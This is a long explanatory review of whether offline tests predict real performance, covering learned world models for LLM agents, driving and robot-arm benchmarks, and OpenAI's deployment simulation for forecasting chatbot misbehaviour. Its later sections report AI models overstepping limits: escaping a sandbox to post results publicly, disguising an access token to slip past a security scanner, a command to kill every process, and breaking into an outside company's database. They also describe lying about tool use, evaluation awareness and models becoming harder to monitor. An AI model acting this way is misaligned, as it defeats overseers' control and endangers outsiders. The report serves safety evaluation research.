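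The averages are close in the two environments with fixed rules, but the errors for some individual agents are large. In ScienceWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than GPT-4-turbo in the real environment and slightly worse in the learned one. The learned model predicted single steps in ScienceWorld with 98.6% accuracy, but if its errors were independent, about a third of 30-step runs would still contain at least one. The learned versions of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also received a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent, and an evaluator may not have such a description.

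*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned world model designed for off-policy evaluation. It compresses each observation, such as a web page, into 64 numbers. The agent reads a translated version of these numbers and chooses an action. A diffusion model then generates the next observation all at once, which avoids the errors that can build up when a model writes it token by token. These steps repeat until the model predicts that the task has ended. Another part of the model predicts the reward.

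They tested it on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. For each agent, they made five versions that took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their actions at random, and checked whether the learned world ranked them correctly. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 for the learned world and −0.61 for importance sampling, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and one doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10^20 on HotpotQA, where the real scores were below 0.2.

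The rankings are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers' published scores show that ranking the more random version lower would have done at least as well in all five tests of a single agent. The researchers knew about this kind of problem, since they modified one competing method because the assumption that randomness hurts performance had been enough for it to score about 0.9. A sixth test, which ranked ten versions of two HotpotQA agents together, gave a correlation of 0.81.

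The estimated scores themselves were much too high:

| Agent's task | Real score, no random actions | Estimate | Real score, all random actions | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld, first agent | 0.153 | 0.554 | 0.000 | 0.541 |
| ALFWorld, second agent | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
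| WebShop | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In ALFWorld, agents that acted entirely at random never succeeded, yet their estimated scores were 0.541 and 0.778. The researchers claim only that the method ranks agents, not that its scores are accurate. One likely reason for the errors is that the logs contained few successes. For the first ALFWorld agent, about nine of the 256 logged runs succeeded, and training counted each success five times to compensate.

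The design may add its own bias. It steers each predicted observation towards futures in which the agent's preferred actions are likely, although a real web page doesn't depend on what its visitor will do next. The paper justifies this with a proof that the steered runs match the agent's real ones under ideal conditions, but the proof omits the division by the reference's action probabilities. If the reference turns left 90% of the time and the agent half the time, the paper's formula would have the agent turn left 90% of the time. Steering did improve the WebShop ranking, so it may still be useful in practice even though the proof doesn't support it.

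Errors outside the logged region are likely to make the agent look too much like the reference. The researchers deliberately keep predicted observations close to the logged data, and the model's list of possible actions comes mostly from the logs. On HotpotQA, the model distinguishes only between searching, looking something up, finishing and an unknown action. The road world's logs contain no turns. If a model like this were trained on them and predicted more Road after a turn, it would give A, B and D the full reward of 1,000.

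Testing the model on logs held back from training wouldn't reveal this, because those logs also contain only Road. In their own experiments, Liu, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent relation between the model's error on held-out logs and the accuracy of its evaluations. Li, Wang and colleagues used a more direct test. They took the actions that agents had chosen in the learned world and replayed them in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agents' ordinary runs in ALFWorld, but only 67% as often in WebShop. But this test requires taking the actions in the real environment, so replaying one of D's turns would send a car into Pit.

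## Do offline scores predict how driving and robot policies perform when they run?

Offline scores show fairly well whether a policy is learning from its data, but they often fail to show which of two policies will drive better or finish more tasks. Researchers in driving and robotics have tested this repeatedly because scoring a policy on a log is quick and safe, while every run on a real robot takes someone's time and a run on a public road can hurt people.

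In open-loop evaluation, the policy receives recorded states and the evaluator scores what it would do in each. Its actions don't affect the next state, which is always one that the human driver reached. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls the car or robot, often in a simulator, and its actions determine what it sees next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, explains that open-loop scores use the expert's distribution of states and closed-loop scores use the policy's own. The two methods therefore correspond to reference-state and own-state measurement, though not exactly. Closed-loop tests usually record results, such as collisions and completed routes, instead of differences from the reference's actions, so they come closer to measuring value loss.

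In the road world, an open-loop test would favour A over B, and a closed-loop test would favour B.

The survey gives three other reasons why the two kinds of score disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise sensible alternatives to what the human did, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a plan into steering. A gap between the scores therefore doesn't prove that the choice of states caused it.

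### Steering error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, 2018) trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, a simulated city. They measured each model's steering error on recordings of an automated expert, then let the model drive and counted how many of 25 trips it completed. They repeated this at several points in each model's training.

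The table shows how strongly offline error correlated with driving success in an unfamiliar town and weather. Ignoring the sign, 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Offline test | Correlation with success |
| --- | --- |
| Front camera, mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Same, on recordings with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Same error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Front camera, mean absolute error | 0.61 |
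| Front camera, errors in choosing left, straight or right | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.39 means the usual error accounts for only about 15% of the variation in success. The biggest improvement came from changing the states used to measure the error. Disturbing the expert's steering produces examples of recovery. The two extra cameras face 30 degrees to the left and right, so they show roughly what a driver would see after turning off course. Both changes add states near the expert's path without running the agent.

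Some changes to the error measure also improved the correlation. Adding up the errors over several steps didn't, even though a steady error to one side should do more harm than errors that cancel out.

These figures cover only the half of the models that scored better on each offline measure. Leaving out the worst models usually lowers a correlation, so offline error may be more useful for rejecting very bad models than for choosing among good ones. Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models with similar prediction error. One completed most of its trips, and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large but momentary error, such as a wrong turn, barely changes an average over hours of driving.

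### Matching the human driver and driving well

Five years later, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues found that the planners that best matched human drivers were among the worst at driving (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). They tested planners in 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. The open-loop score compares a planner's path for the next eight seconds with the path the human took. The closed-loop scores cover collisions, progress and staying on the road. All scores run from 0 to 100.

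| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, traffic reacts | Closed-loop, traffic replays the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Replay of the human's path | 100 | 80 | 94 |

For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the score in reacting traffic is −0.77, so planners that rank high on one tend to rank low on the other. PDM-Open is a small neural network whose only inputs are the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route. It predicts the human's path very well, but when it drives, it extrapolates its own errors and can leave the road. IDM is a rule published in 2000 that follows the centre line and keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. It may choose a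 different lane from the human, which is harmless but greatly lowers its open-loop score. PDM-Closed simulates 15 variations on IDM and picks the best. Its score of 92 may be inflated because it picks by a formula much like the benchmark's own, but plain IDM, which has no such selection step, also beat every learned planner.

PDM-Hybrid shows that not all of this disagreement comes from the states. It uses a neural network to adjust only the part of PDM-Closed's plan beyond two seconds. The simulator's controller never uses that part, so the car drives the same way, but the planner's open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. Dauner and colleagues recommend scoring only about the first two seconds, and advise against using open-loop scores as the main evidence of driving performance.

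The closed-loop scores have faults too. The human's own path scored only 80 when other cars reacted, partly because the controller sometimes drifted from it. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, reports that driving benchmarks have borrowed comfort scores from one another without checking that the scores still measure what they originally did.

### The robot arm that never starts

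In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) used a real robot arm that had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study covers four types of policy trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Cowling scored 82 policies on 25 demonstrations kept out of training and compared these offline scores with the results of 930 runs on the robot.

Within each type, policies with lower held-out error succeeded more often, with rank correlations between error and success from −0.23 to −0.88. But training on more demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate, and the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict success.

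Policy types with larger errors tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. Some of this came from scoring the types over different lengths of time, since errors grow further into the future. But the type with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in only 3 of 110 runs.

In 96% of that version's runs, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrators often paused before moving, and the correct action during the pause was to stay still. A policy that predicts one action at a time could match 534 of the 535 frames in an average held-out demonstration, miss only the frame where the arm first moves, and never start moving when it runs by itself. The car that copied its own braking had the same fault.

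Two of the types, SmolVLA and π0.5, were scored over the same length of time, so their errors are directly comparable. With 200 demonstrations, the results were:

| | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out action error | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all runs | 38% | 73% |
| Success in runs where the arm started | 71% | 73% |

Nearly all of the difference in success comes from whether the arm started. Removing the pauses from Diffusion Policy's training data raised its success from 5% to 49%, although its score on held-out demonstrations became slightly worse. The pauses were also removed from the held-out demonstrations, so the scores before and after aren't strictly comparable. Lighting also mattered. The room was dimmer during the runs than in the recordings, and in a brighter test the original Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 runs instead of 2.

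Developers also use held-out error to choose which saved version, or checkpoint, of a policy to keep. Cowling cites an earlier robot study, robomimic, in which the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss could perform 50–100% worse than the best one. For diffusion policies, part of the problem is that the loss measures how well the network repairs a deliberately corrupted demonstration. In Cowling's tests, this loss rose several-fold during training, while the error in the policy's final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training a tenth of the way through. But Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot, so the study doesn't show whether earlier ones would have succeeded less often.

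### Scoring states near the recorded path

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to get some of the benefits of closed-loop testing without simulating every step. Their method, pseudo-simulation, works in two stages:

1. The policy plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. A simple simulator carries out the plan and scores it for collisions, staying on the road, progress and similar results.
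2. The policy plans again from about a dozen synthetic camera views, rendered in advance around the point that the human driver reached four seconds later. The simulator scores each plan in the same way.

The final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. The second-stage score is a weighted average, with most weight on the views closest to where the policy's first plan ended. This weighting approximates measuring the policy in the states it would reach itself, one plan ahead, but it uses states that the researchers prepared before they knew anything about the policy.

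They compared the method with closed-loop scores for 83 planners, all variants of five basic designs:

| Offline score | Correlation with closed-loop score |
| --- | --- |
| Distance from the human's path | Almost none |
| nuPlan's open-loop score | Almost none |
| Simulated results from recorded scenes only | 0.83 |
| Pseudo-simulation | 0.89 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring plans by their results instead of their distance from the human's plan. The extra states added the last 0.06. The closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds, so errors had little time to build up, and the extra states might matter more on a longer drive.

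In a separate test, one planner scored 62.3 on real camera images and 61.0 on synthetic versions of the same views. Its score fell to 44.2 on synthetic views away from the human's path. Rendering faults can't explain most of that drop, because the planner recognised the road and other vehicles almost as well in both sets of synthetic views.

Pseudo-simulation still can't detect several kinds of departure. The synthetic views lie at most 2 metres to either side of the human's position and within 20 degrees of the human's heading. Cao and colleagues also removed starting points that already broke a rule, such as being off the road, so the test doesn't show whether a policy can recover from such a state. The test ends after the second plan, so it misses errors that take longer to develop. If a policy's first plan ends far from all the prepared views, the weights still add up to 1, so the score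 still comes from the nearest views. The researchers don't claim that the score predicts performance on real roads.

### Simple turns in 2026

Driving researchers still compare models mainly on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores plans from recorded scenes. Its second version added pseudo-simulation. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on NAVSIM can make an ordinary turn, on 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real streets. The table shows the percentage of turns passed by each of the four released models with a score on NAVSIM's second version.

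| Model | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

On NAVSIM's own turns, 86–95% of these models' plans succeeded, even under a stricter rule. The model with the lowest NAVSIM score, garage, had the best average across the three simulators. But results also differed between simulators, and models tended to do best on the one their developers had used. A closed-loop result from one simulator may therefore be a poor predictor of results in another.

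The scores around 90 probably leave out NAVSIM's second stage. On the official two-stage test, DrivoR scored 54.5, and the share of its plans that kept to the lane fell from 94.8% on the recorded views to 56.0% on the synthetic ones. The official test uses unusually difficult scenes, which partly explains the lower score, but pseudo-simulation may reveal more of the problem than the table shows.

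Gao and colleagues also measured how often garage's plan, two seconds ahead, left a 1-metre corridor around the human's path inside a junction. It did so on 2–3% of frames at recorded states and on 12% at states garage reached by itself. Some of the increase may be because the car was already off the path.

Small errors in heading caused many of the failures. Rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had passed, but only when the car was rotated towards a particular side. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan for the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees, made about half of the failed turns succeed.

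Training on the agent's own states helped here too. A model designed only to stay in its lane passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Further training on driving logs raised this to 51%, and DAgger in the simulator raised it to 76%.

### When offline scores do predict performance

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a much closer match between scores on NAVSIM's first version and scores on Bench2Drive, which runs each model on 220 short simulated routes. Across published results for eight methods, the rank correlation was 0.90. The correlation between distance from the human's path and Bench2Drive scores was only −0.36 across seven methods, which could easily be chance.

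The sample was only eight methods, which ranged from very weak to very strong. Among the top three on NAVSIM, with scores from 91.6 to 93.5, the Bench2Drive scores were 67, 89 and 83. SafeDrive, which scored 67, had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it drove cautiously and lost points on Bench2Drive for being slow. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but over a whole route it can mean missing a green light and eventually running out of time.

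Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study, which found that within one family of models, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop loss fell. The relationship didn't hold between families. The trend within a family resembles the robot results, in which error and success improved together as one type of policy received more data. A developer can use such a trend to judge whether more training is worthwhile, but not to choose between different designs.

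Policies also do better where they can easily recover from errors. In the Odyssey simulator, four models passed only 33–56% of turns but 87–91% of equally long stretches of straight road, where a car that drifts can steer back. For SmolVLA, held-out error predicted success well once the arm had started, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Those runs lasted at most 30 seconds and mostly involved situations that also appeared in the demonstrations.

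Dense coverage may help for the same reason. When the robot policies had only 12 demonstrations, they tended to fail more often if the ball was far from every position in the training data. With 200 demonstrations, every test position was within 11 millimetres of one in the data, and distance no longer mattered. This is weak evidence because there were only ten test positions. Covering more ball positions did not help the arms that never moved, because the demonstrations had no examples of an arm that had waited too long and then started.

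Recent surveys treat open-loop scores as supporting evidence. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that these scores can't measure accumulated errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends reporting at least one test on real logs and one closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts. Some of the missing states are easy to add once someone has identified them. Cowling proposes showing each robot policy the opening frames of a demonstration and checking whether its actions would move the arm within a second, but has not yet tested whether this predicts which arms will start moving.

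## Do replayed conversations predict how a new language model will behave?

Replayed conversations predict fairly well how often a new chat model will misbehave in its next reply, but there is much less evidence that they work for agents that act for hours between messages. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published its method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

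### How the simulation works

Suppose that people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior.
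4. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real GPT-5.4 conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

This method measures the agent, GPT-5.4, on states from the reference policy, GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 wrote any earlier replies in the kept text, or prefix. Reference-state divergence measures differences between the two models' probabilities, but this method counts bad replies, so a harmless change of wording doesn't affect the result.

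The reference policy supplies the states only up to the start of the reply. GPT-5.4 then continues from its own words, so the grader can see one mistake lead to another within a reply. The replay ends with that reply, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.4 would continue a conversation after making mistakes in earlier replies.

Suppose a new chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to make a certain false claim in each reply, and repeats the claim in every later reply once it starts. The old chatbot never makes the claim. Replaying the old chatbot's conversations would give a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the new chatbot's average rate would be 5.5 in 1,000 in real conversations of ten replies and 49 in 1,000 in conversations of 100 replies. The new chatbot behaves like Agent A, which rarely leaves Road but then stays in Ditch. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating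 several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, so this pattern may be uncommon among the behaviors they tracked.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) explains why the new model has to write its own replies. Many tests score a fixed set of candidate answers, which may not include anything the model would write itself. Letting the model write its own answers solves this problem if the prompts are the same in testing and in use. But in a conversation, the prompt includes the model's earlier replies, so changing the model also changes the prompts.

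The rate of misbehavior can then change by as much as the TV between the old and new distributions of prefixes. This guarantee is very weak for rare behavior, because a TV of only 0.01 would allow a change of 1,000 bad replies per 100,000, about three times the highest rate in any category for GPT-5.4. Only experiments can show whether old prefixes are good enough.

### How accurate the forecasts were

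Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and false claims about using a tool.

The researchers tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, in cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging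 Prompts concerned extremist content, where its measured rate was zero for every model and it therefore predicted no change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, equivalent to forecasting 10 bad replies when the true number is 15.

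The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some misbehaviors are over 100 times as common as others and the common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The table shows five of the 20 categories, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
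| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which no forecast based on past rates could do. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.

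Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

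Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, but before looking at the results, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. They later corrected two errors that had favored the simulation, which left the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in forecasting rates only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). They advise against treating this result as confirmation.

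The audit for new kinds of misbehavior has had one success, with calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. As the exit-state argument implies, the older model's conversations only had to contain situations in which GPT-5.1 would start to behave differently, even if they contained no calculator hacking. But the researchers ran this test in retrospect, on one fairly common behavior, and they call it limited evidence.

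Rare failures are much harder to find. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterward, as Uesato and colleagues did with simulated robots. Williams and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing for rare failures, especially if the new model has abilities that old conversations don't prompt it to use.

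### Were the old prefixes to blame?

The 21-fold error might seem to show the danger of using another model's states. To check, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote replies to prefixes from its own real conversations. They could then split each forecast error into two factors:

Forecast rate / real rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes / rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's prefixes / real rate)

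The first factor compares two replays by the same model in the same software, so it shows the effect of the prefixes. The second compares a replay with real ChatGPT conversations on the same kind of prefixes, so it shows how faithfully the replay reproduces ChatGPT. The factors can cancel, so if old prefixes doubled a rate and the replay software halved it, the forecast would be exactly right.

The largest errors came mainly from the replay software. If it had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the system that generated the replayed replies and the one that serves real users.

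The small effect of the prefixes makes sense for chat, because users write much of each prefix and can correct the model or change the subject. The first message in a conversation doesn't depend on any of the model's replies. For a similar reason, the handwriting program gained little from DAgger.

The 2.5-fold error is still larger than the 1.5-fold change that the researchers count as large. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability. People who hear that a new model can run a long project may start asking it to, and the old conversations won't contain those requests.

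Prefixes also change for reasons unrelated to the new model. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when OpenAI released the next. Some of this variation may come from updates to the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model. The researchers sampled prefixes from a long period, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

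### Replaying much older conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let their anonymised conversations be published. These prefixes are therefore several years and several models out of date.

The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Predictions based on these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less in a category were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but still often wrong.

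*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a follow-up with five OpenAI models, found that old conversations predicted behavior least accurately in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. The raw errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few rates near zero could inflate that figure, but the errors were also significantly larger on a measure that allows for sampling noise. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study had no more than two user messages, so they contain few examples of long tasks.

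The choice of conversations seems to matter less for ranking models overall. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge how often 15 models from four companies misbehaved on WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures, in which case the agreement is little evidence about rare and serious ones.

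### Replaying agents that use tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the next, and many of them change what it sees later. When the new model replays such a turn, the log supplies only the starting point, and the model's own actions determine most of the states that follow. The replay is then a form of own-state measurement, if the tools respond as they would in real use.

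To avoid giving an unreleased model access to live systems, Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave it four sources of help:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated tool call can get the original result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services

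They tested this on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 redid the last turn, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then compared the real and simulated versions and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of comparisons without the extra help and in 49.5% with all four sources, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

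However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original conversation is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. Like the learned environment models used in off-policy evaluation, the simulator may then have to extrapolate to actions that aren't in the log. The average could easily hide this problem. If the simulated tools were perfect in 99% of runs and obviously fake in the rest, the judge would also be fooled 49.5% of the time, and the remaining 1% could include the runs that matter most.

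The researchers also checked whether simulated tools gave realistic rates of misbehavior. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own work, the rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. This is the easiest case, because the same model is likely to take a similar path. The replays with GPT-5.5 predicted more misbehavior in most categories.

### A model that kept trying

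OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model that acted in ways its predecessors had not. The model can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, employees saw failures that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access.

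In one of OpenAI's examples, an internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. It was told to post the results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's rules called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the software barrier meant to keep it off the internet), found one, and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met the barrier.

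The earlier models' logs would therefore include the barrier but not what an agent does after an hour of failed attempts to get past it. The barrier is the exit state, so a replay that started there could in principle reveal the difference. But the replay would have to run long enough, and the simulated sandbox would need a weakness that nobody knew about. A language model simulating the sandbox might just keep refusing access.

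In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together when the program ran. OpenAI notes that each step can look acceptable by itself even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. A grader that checks one action at a time could miss such a sequence even if it saw every state.

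OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether deployment simulation was among the tests that missed these failures, so the failures are not direct evidence against it. But they show how much the states an agent reaches can change when it becomes more persistent.

OpenAI responded by building new tests from the incidents, training the model to remember instructions during long runs, and adding a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one case they missed, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. Whether that case is low severity depends on whether severity is judged by what happened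 or by what the model tried to do.

Like DAgger, the new tests use states that the agent reached by itself. They cover only failures that have already happened, and collecting those states meant letting the agent run. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes a worse case that OpenAI disclosed a day later. Two models without their usual safeguards, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated test and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Measuring an agent on its own states may therefore expose outsiders to a risk they haven't accepted.

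### When the model can recognise a test

A test can also fail because its states look like a test. Suppose an agent stays on Road whenever it sees a sign for a test track, but otherwise drives into Ditch. If every test state includes the sign and no real road does, more testing will never reveal the problem. Researchers call a model's ability to notice such cues "evaluation awareness".

Replayed conversations should contain fewer cues that the model is being tested, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this using conversations and test runs by GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation or run came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was being tested and for reasoning about how people oversee it.

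| Source | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Alignment tests | 99.99–100% | 1.2–26.8% | 61.9–76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The traditional tests were easy to identify from features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations that the model misclassified resembled tests, with users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

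These results don't fully show that a new model would mistake a replay for real use. The simulated conversations used GPT-5.2's own prefixes, whereas a forecast uses prefixes from an older model. A new model might detect that the earlier replies differ from its own. Similar percentages also don't prove that the two sets look the same, because the model might classify the same homework questions as tests in both. A stricter check would show the model a real and a replayed conversation and ask which is which, as the researchers did for simulated tools.

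Models showed explicit signs of suspecting a test somewhat less often in simulated conversations than in real ones. One participant in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes this to tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, which can make a model suspect a test. Replays without simulated tools may have fewer of these surprises. That would be a serious omission, because Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

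OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An evaluator therefore can't assume that models behave better when they suspect a test, and can't simply adjust a test's misbehavior rate upward to correct for it. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their rates were misleading.

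Two of the three measures of awareness, and the grading of some misbehavior, depend on the model writing down its thoughts. Fabricating facts, for example, means presenting something as true when the chain of thought indicates otherwise. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model stops writing such thoughts down, the measured rates can fall both in simulation and after release, and the forecast will look accurate even though the graders missed the same misbehavior in both cases.
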